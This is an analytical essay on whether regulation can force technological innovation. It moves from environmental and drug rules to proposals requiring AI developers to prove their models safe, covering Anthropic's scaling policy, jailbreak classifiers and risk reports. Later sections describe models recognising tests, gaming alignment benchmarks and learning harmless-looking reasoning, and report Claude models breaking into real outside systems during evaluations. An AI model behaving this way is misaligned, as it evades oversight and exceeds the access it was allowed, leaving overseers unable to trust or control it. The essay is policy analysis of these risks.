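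*Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) examined the 84 most cited papers published from 2016 to 2022. These papers confirmed the weak form of the hypothesis most often and rejected the strong and narrow forms much more often than the weak one. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a positive effect on innovation overall. The OECD nevertheless calls the evidence inconclusive because results differ depending on whether studies examine countries, industries or firms. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes increased research and productivity in developed economies but had limited effect in developing ones.

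Measuring a rule's strictness by compliance costs causes further confusion. An old factory may spend more than a new one to comply with the same rule. And if firms invent a cheaper way to comply, their costs fall, so a successful rule can look as if it had become weaker.

Overall, the evidence supports the weak form fairly well. The dispute over the narrow form matters less for technology forcing than it might seem, because most studies of that form do not address how far a standard went beyond existing technology.

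### What patent studies leave out

A patent shows that an invention is new, but the invention may not work well enough to sell. Airbag patenting responded to regulation during decades when the government kept postponing its deadlines. Patents mentioning electric vehicles rose for most of the 1990s, while California's quota failed to produce an affordable electric car. Patents alone would make both rules look successful long before the products were ready.

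Companies may also pay for the required research by spending less on other things. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether this happened. A British study covering 2000 to 2006 found that strict environmental rules reduced investment in other kinds of innovation, and research on American paper mills suggests that firms moved investment from productivity to pollution control. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no such effect on patents for combustion engines, but carmakers could have cut back elsewhere.

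National rules make a control group hard to find. Every company selling cars in the United States, foreign or domestic, faced the 1970 limits, so researchers can't observe the same industry without the law. They can compare periods, or firms with different exposure to a rule, but recessions and oil price changes occurred over the same years.

The choice of cases may also make regulation look more effective than it is. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah find that researchers have concentrated on established industries and well-known types of rule. Mandates that led to little or nothing, or that governments withdrew early, leave fewer patents and products to study. Averages from this literature therefore probably overstate how often an ambitious new rule will work.

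### Rules that require evidence

In most of these studies, the law required cleaner equipment. Drug regulation is closer to a requirement for assurance, since a company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report mixed effects. Drug trials add cost, risk and delay, which generally discourages new medicines. But official approval assures buyers of a drug's quality, which can make developing a good one more worthwhile. A Swedish study found that stricter rules increased patents and productivity in the short term.

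Large companies may cope better with such rules than small ones. A study of American and British drug companies from 1960 to 1980 found that regulation made research less productive at smaller firms, while larger firms benefited from having fewer competitors. The burden also depends on how the regulator works. In China, improving the approval process encouraged innovation, and during the COVID-19 pandemic regulators sped up vaccine development by reviewing results as they arrived.

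These studies count medicines and patents and measure research productivity. They show what happens to drug development when companies must prove safety, but not whether the requirement leads to better ways of proving it. Drug companies also already had a suitable method, since medical researchers had been running randomized trials for more than a decade when American law began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Better evidence that a rule can improve measurement comes from individual cases, such as workplace gas detectors and portable exhaust testers, though in both cases scientists already knew what they wanted to measure.

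Information security is another area where buyers can't easily see whether a product works. An American study from 2007 found that security regulation encouraged technology companies to innovate because customers needed products to help them comply. That is evidence of a larger market for security products, but not necessarily of better security. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah also cite Luke Stewart, who distinguishes inventions that help a firm comply with a rule from those that help it avoid the rule. Stewart associates avoidance with narrowly written rules.

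For workplace safety, a 2021 study using 2018 data from South Korea found that companies with a positive view of safety regulation were more innovative than others. It is unclear which came first, since innovative companies may find the rules easier to meet.

Legal liability makes a company pay for harm its products cause. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that moderate liability can encourage innovation by making customers more confident in new products, but very strict liability may discourage radical ones.

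### Published conditions for success

ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from a think tank in Washington, lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely:

1. Firms expect compliance to be expensive.
2. Higher authorities are unlikely to make the regulator back down.
3. The threat of enforcement is legitimate and credible.
4. The industry expects the rules to keep getting stricter.
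5. There are many promising technical ways to comply.
6. Regulated firms have resources to spare.
7. They compete with each other.
8. They cannot easily move production to places with weaker rules.
9. The regulator uses performance standards.
10. The process of making and applying the rule encourages people to share information openly.
11. The regulator understands the industry well.
12. Technology policy, such as public research funding, supports the rule.

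According to ITIF, no single condition or combination guarantees success, and a rule can succeed without all twelve. The list is more useful as a set of questions than as a score, because nobody has established how much weight each condition deserves. Some of the conditions also conflict with each other. Firms have a reason to hide what they can do if they expect every advance to bring a stricter rule, and competitors may not want to share what they know.

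ITIF contrasts scrubbers, which became much cheaper than power companies had predicted, with California's 1990 electric car quota, which the state had to scale back. The fifth condition explains much of this difference. Engineers could make a clogged scrubber more reliable by improving its chemistry and operation, but nobody knew which battery would become cheap enough. This is one of the conditions regulators can influence least. ITIF advises regulators to study the conditions they cannot control first, and to set long-term goals that assume falling costs only if those conditions look favorable.

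Writers in this field disagree most about how much uncertainty regulators should leave. Porter and van der Linde wanted as little as possible. Ashford, Ayers and Stone, who in 1985 reviewed ten cases of regulation, agreed that too much uncertainty can stop innovation, but thought that too little leads firms to do only the minimum. Taylor and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the government reviews a standard about every five years and firms expect it to tighten as the technology improves. ITIF would also let the regulator loosen standards and schedules, provided the regulator knows the industry well enough to judge firms' progress for itself.

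## Demands for AI safety assurance and what followed them, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety before selling their systems, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). He admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threatened human existence. By December 2026 several governments had passed laws on frontier models, but these mostly required developers to describe their safety work, and the closest equivalent to a technology-forcing rule for AI safety was one that a developer had imposed on itself.

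### Russell's red lines

People worried about AI were already discussing the idea. In April 2023, Akash had argued in *Reframing the burden of proof* that companies should prove their models safe, so that auditors would not have to prove them dangerous.

Since nobody could define safety in full, Russell proposed basic requirements, which he called necessary but not sufficient. A company would have to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed a real person. It would also need a demonstrably effective way to shut the system down. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (December 2023) goes further and calls for proofs, before release, that a system will not cross such "red lines".

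A regulator can enforce the July version by waiting for a violation and ordering the product off the market, but the December version requires a method for showing that a system will never do something. Nobody had such a method for large language models.

Russell predicted both times that his rules would make developers do more research on predictable and controllable AI. In December he called this "an important side-effect", so his case doesn't depend on it. If the research failed, unsafe systems would stay off the market, which he was willing to accept. Someone who supports the duty mainly as a way to produce the research needs better evidence that it will work.

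The World Economic Forum (2025) also expects that banning certain AI behaviours would encourage people to develop tools for monitoring and enforcing the ban. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* makes this prediction most explicitly, arguing that aviation, medicine and nuclear power had no mature safety science when regulators first set standards, and that "the pressure of the standard" produced it. Medicine is a poor example, because drug companies could already use randomized trials.

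Taken literally, a duty to prove safety would ban frontier models until somebody found a proof. A regulator unwilling to ban them might accept a very long document that only a large company could afford to write, or a proof of something too narrow to matter. Russell's red lines are an attempt to find narrow claims that do matter. Some would still be very hard to prove, such as that a model won't defame anyone, because whether a sentence is defamatory depends on facts about the person as well as on how the model works.

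### One chance in 100,000

*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a more detailed scheme, in which a regulator would list categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each, and a developer would have to present evidence that its activities stayed below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

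The model for this is nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, and the paper's illustrative limits don't specify a time period.

Testing alone would not provide the assurance demanded. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 tests without a failure. A developer could automate that many tests, but the result would apply only to prompts like the ones tested, and an attacker will search for unusual prompts that cause failures. The result would also be weak evidence of safety if the model behaved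 differently when it detected a test.

*Affirmative safety* therefore suggests adding evidence about a model's internal workings and how its developer trained it. In one proposed exercise, testers give a developer 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer sees only cases in which all the models behave identically, so it has to identify the deceptive ones from their internals. The exercise would give researchers a score to improve, so it is a promising start on an agreed measure. However, a model that testers deliberately made deceptive may be easier to detect than one that became deceptive by accident.

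The paper acknowledges that these methods were immature in 2024. Research on model internals had not yet produced findings that meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety, and nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model would report its beliefs accurately. A law demanding such evidence by a fixed date would have required researchers to discover how to produce it as well as build a product.

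Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell has since also supported a numerical limit, under which developers would have to show that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more gradual scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from audits of limited duration to continuous checking that could withstand deception. A government could require the first level now and set later dates for the others, though the value of an audit that verifies a developer's claims depends on how useful those claims are.

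### What the law required by late 2026

California came close to a stricter law in 2024. Its Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* collects the arguments of critics, who doubted that anyone could foresee the important risks and thought companies reporting on themselves might comply only superficially.

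CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators therefore mostly enacted technology-following rules.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company for not following its own framework, but the company decides how demanding that framework is, which gives it a reason to promise less. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although developers would have written their own protocols and judged what was reasonable. The governor signed the law after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks.

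The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice adds that a company should proceed with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, but the company largely chooses the criteria for that judgment. The act also requires conformity assessments for AI in certain high-risk uses, but a July 2026 amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

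In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before release. But *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes how the government effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model on June 12, 2026, by issuing an export control directive. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed to make the model safe.

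The directive shows that the government can take a frontier model off the market very quickly. But a penalty without a published standard gives researchers no target. Anthropic's competitors could learn from the episode that a jailbreak might lead to a penalty, but not how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be.

Federal proposals leave a similar gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, private auditors would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's federal proposal would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator stop the release.

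Around the end of July 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal required developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately. ARI was preparing readers for its own plan, so it had a reason to stress the gap. The claim also fits American law better than EU law, which does require companies to reduce risks. No American law passed since then seems to have added a requirement that safety practices be adequate.

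The claim about proposals was soon out of date, because ARI published one, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It would have a federal regulator set minimum standards and check whether developers follow their frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop until they resolved the dispute.

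ARI writes that "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it", which would leave room for technology-forcing standards. But in its main example, a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard and the regulator responds by requiring more in the next cycle. That is closer to a "best available technology" rule, and it could give developers a reason not to disclose their best safeguards.

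| Rule or proposal | What the developer must do | Who decides whether the model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a safety framework | Mainly the developer |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer at first, under EU supervision |
| CAISI testing | Nothing, since testing is voluntary | Nobody |
| Export directive of June 2026 | Withdraw the model | The administration, without a published standard |
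| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Undergo outside audits | Nobody before release; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| ARI's plan | Meet minimum federal standards | The regulator |

### Anthropic's self-imposed rule

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included protection against people with modest resources who wanted help making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what they should contain.

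A legal standard such as the 1970 exhaust limits takes effect on a set date, but the RSP's requirements took effect when a model reached a certain level of capability. So nobody knew the lead time in advance, and the company could shorten it by advancing its own models' capabilities.

Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies and later led the revision of Anthropic's RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists creating "forcing functions" as the first goal. He hoped that if a company said publicly that a certain capability was unsafe without a certain safeguard, it would work hard to have the safeguard ready and avoid embarrassment. He did not expect companies to stop while competitors continued, and METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for that situation.

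The best evidence that this worked is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. To meet ASL-3, the company built classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in this area without something very like the RSP.

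Much of the work was organizational. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and persuade partners selling the models to use the same protections. A public goal helped because busy departments could see that the company's leaders wanted the work done.

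This testimony comes from people who designed and ran the policy, though they are more believable because they also describe its failures. It is harder to say what would have happened without the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have built similar classifiers, which suggests that they either followed its example or had other reasons to build them. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort. The engineers were improving an existing kind of tool, and they could check their progress by trying to break it.

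The security half of ASL-3 went less smoothly. Employees disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled insiders with permission to use the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Karnofsky thinks this protection was unrealistic in the time available, and that the standard was fairly easy to meet without it. The company put much of its effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected more ordinary security work as a result.

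### Why Anthropic loosened the promise

The higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, caused more trouble because people generally understood them to require protection against government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. A report by the research organization RAND, which Anthropic cites, says that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible".

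According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The policy also gave people a strong incentive to conclude in risk assessments that a model had not crossed any of the higher thresholds, because the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to stop. Karnofsky felt this pressure, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

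In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. It gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The table compares the two versions, using the company's texts and Karnofsky's account.

| | Before February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
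| Training or releasing more dangerous models | Only with safeguards that keep risk acceptable | No general promise to wait; the company explains its decision |
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Attackers backed by governments | Protection expected at higher levels, mostly undefined | Ambitious security research, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
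| Deadlines | When a model reaches a capability threshold | Public target dates, which are not binding |
| Public evidence | A report on the ASL-3 safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. But Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about these recommendations, and promises to follow them only where it can be confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

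OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first RSP. In December 2023 OpenAI said it would release a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind likewise warned in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on what other companies did. ARI says all three companies have walked back or worked around their commitments in the past two years.

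*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain promises it won't fulfil. But it warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Competition and technical difficulty both contributed to Anthropic's retreat. If a law held every developer to the same standard, none would fall behind its competitors by waiting for safeguards. The law would not by itself solve the technical problem of stopping the most capable attackers, but it could give developers time to solve it.

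Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best with a target that is "ambitious but achievable". The RSP's original targets came from asking what would make the risk low. The 90 percent cut in car exhaust also began as a health estimate, but engineers turned out to be able to achieve it. The ASL-4 targets turned out not to be achievable, at least on the timetable Anthropic expected.

### A dated target for better testing

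One goal under the new policy tests whether a deadline can improve measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty. The goal covered classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed and called the goal a research problem.

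Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The company reports finishing this work on October 6, almost three months early.

This is a small success for voluntary technology forcing, though for a test rather than a safeguard. The target worked partly because it set a clear comparison, requiring the system to find more substantial flaws than the outsiders did. Anthropic also already had a technical approach in mind, and it judged the result itself. Finding more jailbreaks is useful but can't show that none remain.

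### The assurance gap in late 2026

Anthropic can't say with confidence how much its models would help someone make a biological weapon. The models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon also takes practical skill. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

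The gap is probably wider for misalignment, the risk that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic's July policy recommends making a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The company expects to keep meeting this standard but says it can't guarantee that it will, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

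Anthropic writes that while the risk is merely plausible, this argument may be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models cannot yet do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add other support, such as internal monitoring of how models behave and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage users. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and could then manipulate the evidence. An argument that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers will need a different kind of evidence even to maintain the same confidence.

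Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do. His proposals for legislation, listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with nearly the access of employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a strict requirement to assure safety would keep the most advanced systems off the market for a long time, however much research it encouraged.

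Little public data exists on whether any requirement has increased safety research overall. The leading developers do not publish comparable safety spending figures, so nobody can chart spending against changes in the rules, as economists did with car patents. Government spending is easier to see and very small. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. The classifiers and the automated jailbreak system are better evidence because Anthropic connects each to a particular public commitment in its documents, but both commitments were voluntary.

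Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes delay a model without having promised to. At the end of November 2026, it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the company delayed the release, while a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) says it postponed the first stage of training. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

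## Whether the conditions for success hold for AI safety assurance

California's regulators expected electric cars to follow the pattern of the catalytic converter, but batteries were a different kind of problem. Legislators who want AI developers to prove their models safe could make a similar mistake. How likely that is depends on what the developers would have to prove.

Two hypothetical rules are adopted in January 2027 and become binding in January 2030. Under the misuse rule, government testers spend 5,000 hours looking for jailbreaks that make a new frontier model help with a fixed list of tasks in building biological weapons. The developer can release the model only if the testers find no more than two. In this example, the best model today yields twenty. Under the misalignment rule, a developer can release a new frontier model only after demonstrating that the chance of the model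 causing a catastrophe on its own initiative is below 1 in 100,000 a year. No developer could meet either rule today.

### What each rule would measure

The misuse rule meets most of the conditions that the exhaust limits met. An engineer can alter a classifier, have testers attack the model again and see whether the number of successful attacks has fallen. That number is less repeatable than a gas reading, because testers differ in skill and learn from each attempt. Given the crash-test dummy ruling, a court might want evidence that two teams testing the same model got similar results. Automated attackers like the one Anthropic built in 2026 would help, since a regulator could run the same one on every model.

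A low count does not show that the risk is low. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare such attacks with the stress tests that regulators run on banks, because in both cases people mostly test for what they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A safeguard can also do well in a test and then be missing in use. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The regulator would need to check models after release too, as the EPA learned to do with cars.

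The misalignment rule has no equivalent count. Drug regulators can estimate the risk of liver damage because doctors know what it looks like and it happens often enough in trials. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk is perhaps the most important obstacle to approving AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

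In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its argument that misalignment risk is low on eight main claims, for instance that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Some of the supporting claims are weaker, using only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and nobody could convert these words into a probability such as 1 in 100,000. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewing the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reviewers can therefore accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument, which is a problem if the law requires the argument itself to be convincing.

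The best reason for optimism is that regulators often rely on stand-ins for the outcomes they care about. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine the FDA approves most or all new drugs based on measures such as tumour growth, which researchers can observe sooner than deaths. An AI regulator could similarly count how often a model deceives users or tries to switch off monitoring. However, medical researchers can follow patients to find out whether tumour growth predicts death, while nobody has a set of AI catastrophes against which to check these counts.

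### Whether anyone knows the route

Developers already have classifiers that work against misuse, and they know several ways to improve them. They can train the classifiers on more attacks, extend them to every product and make them block fewer harmless requests. This work resembles making a catalyst last 50,000 miles.

Experts disagree about how hard misalignment will be to solve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from the models they have. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, alignment today is roughly where the catalytic converter was in 1971. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that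 things will go well if everyone does their job. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for an audience inside Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

Even if Amodei is right, making a model safe is different from producing evidence that it is safe, and the rule requires both. Some of the evidence that reviewers now find persuasive comes from use after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer that must prove safety before release could first give the model to a small group, but a few thousand users would reveal less than millions would.

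### AI-assisted research and machine-checked proof

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and might also speed up research on assurance, but this will narrow the assurance gap only if they help safety research more than the rest of the field. Suppose human researchers would need six years to develop a reliable measure of misalignment, and AI makes them three times as fast. They would finish in two years, before the rule takes effect. But if AI speeds up the rest of the field equally, the models otherwise expected in 2033 would arrive in 2029, and the measure would have to work on those.

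Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to read much of the redacted evidence, because it had several plausible interpretations.

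Machine-checked proofs are particularly attractive here because a small, well-understood program verifies every step, so people can rely on a proof even if they don't trust the AI system that wrote it. AI systems can now write long proofs that are checked this way, including solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. A developer could use these systems to prove that the software around a model enforces a permission rule, such as never sending a file outside the company without a human's approval. The proof would assume that the hardware works as described.

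However, a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "this model will not cause a catastrophe" is not exact. To make it exact, someone would have to describe the model's surroundings and every relevant kind of harm in mathematical terms. Proofs could therefore make the barriers around a model much more trustworthy, but they would not supply the missing measure of what the model would do if it got past them.

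### Lead time when models change every few months

Congress gave carmakers a little over four years, and the cars of 1975 mostly had the same kind of engine as those of 1970. Frontier models would change far more between 2027 and 2030. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A regulator might learn little about a model released in 2030 from a test designed in 2027.

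Assessment takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15, the date it covered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of that date had been low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that American regulators would need a new law before they could require approval for AI models, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow to keep up with AI.

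But developers can create lead time in a way carmakers could not. A developer that trains its next model later gives researchers more time to understand the current one, whereas postponing a new car did not make the exhaust from the same engine any easier to clean. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. A coordinated slowdown would make a three-year deadline much more realistic, though it would also bring some of the drawbacks that the deadline was meant to avoid.

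### Whether developers would believe the threat

The June 2026 directive makes a threat to block an AI model more believable. Refusing approval for a new model would also be easier than refusing it for a 1975 car, because the developer could keep selling its existing models, while a carmaker that failed the test would have had no new cars to sell. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a reason to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval for future drugs. AI developers release models more often, so they would have at least as much reason.

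On the other hand, politicians have changed their minds before. CSIS notes that OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, when safety was a priority for many governments, but that the federal government has since opposed state rules. Developers could reasonably expect the government to delay a requirement because of competition with China. The details of a law may also weaken the threat. OpenAI's proposed framework includes a compulsory federal evaluation, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a developer could release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline. An agency with too few staff to finish on time would then approve models by default.

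If only one company could meet an enforced rule, it would have the market for new models to itself for a while, a reward probably large enough to stop the developers from all holding back together. Amodei describes a smaller reward that already exists. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but competition for staff is a plausible incentive.

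Independent suppliers would be in a weaker position than the catalyst makers. Engelhard could buy a Ford and test a converter on it, but a firm that wants to sell evidence about misalignment needs access to a model's internals and training, which only the developer can give. Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict what the firm publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A supplier of jailbreak classifiers has less trouble because it can attack any public model and sell the same product to several developers.

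### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

Training can also make safety checks less reliable. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it does. One problem Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* is that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure "quite a lot".

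The misuse rule is less vulnerable because separate classifiers do much of the blocking. A developer could still cheat by making the classifiers stricter for the testers' accounts, so the testers should use ordinary accounts.

After the Volkswagen scandal, EPA began checking cars under conditions it didn't announce. The closest equivalent for AI is to examine what models have done outside planned tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026, and found it only in August while assembling transcripts for METR.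 It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Searches on this scale can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But the developer holds the transcripts, and Anthropic's first search missed a serious case. Past transcripts also cannot show what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had.

### The two rules under the three-part showing

Under the three-part test from the diesel case, an agency defending the two AI rules would have roughly the following to offer.

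| | Misuse rule | Misalignment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical objections | Attackers may invent new methods, but the rule covers only set tasks and hours | Models may behave differently in tests, and nobody has an accepted answer |
| Major steps left | Stronger classifiers in every product, fewer wrongly blocked requests, more consistent testing | An agreed indicator, a check that it predicts real behaviour, and a way to turn it into a probability |
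| Reasons to expect success by 2030 | Recent progress, and engineers can measure each improvement | Expert forecasts that range from a year or two to many years |

The agency could probably defend the misuse rule. It would lose on the misalignment rule, because it can describe the steps only as goals and has no plausible account of how anyone would complete them. The three-part showing restricts agencies but not Congress. Congress set the 90 percent target itself and did not have to show a court that carmakers could reach it. It could also set the misalignment rule itself, which would make the rule easier to defend in court but no easier to meet.

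The misuse rule is much like the limits on exhaust gases in 1970. An imperfect test exists, some prototypes partly work, and engineers know the main reasons they fail. An important difference is that attackers adapt, so a model that passes the test in January may be vulnerable by June.

The misalignment rule is closer to a limit on particulates, which Congress left out in 1970 because there was no reliable way to measure them. Misalignment is even harder to measure, since soot is a physical substance that engineers could collect and weigh once they agreed on a method.

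### What a year's delay would cost

Leventhal sent EPA's decision back in 1973 partly because a needless delay would add little pollution, while a mistaken refusal might shut down carmakers. Suppose AI developers ask for a one-year delay of the misalignment rule. If the regulator grants it, they release new models without assurance, at an expected cost of H in added harm. If the regulator refuses and they cannot comply, the public loses B, the benefit of a year's use of the new models. With q as the chance that developers could comply after all, refusing is better when:

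H > (1 − q) × B

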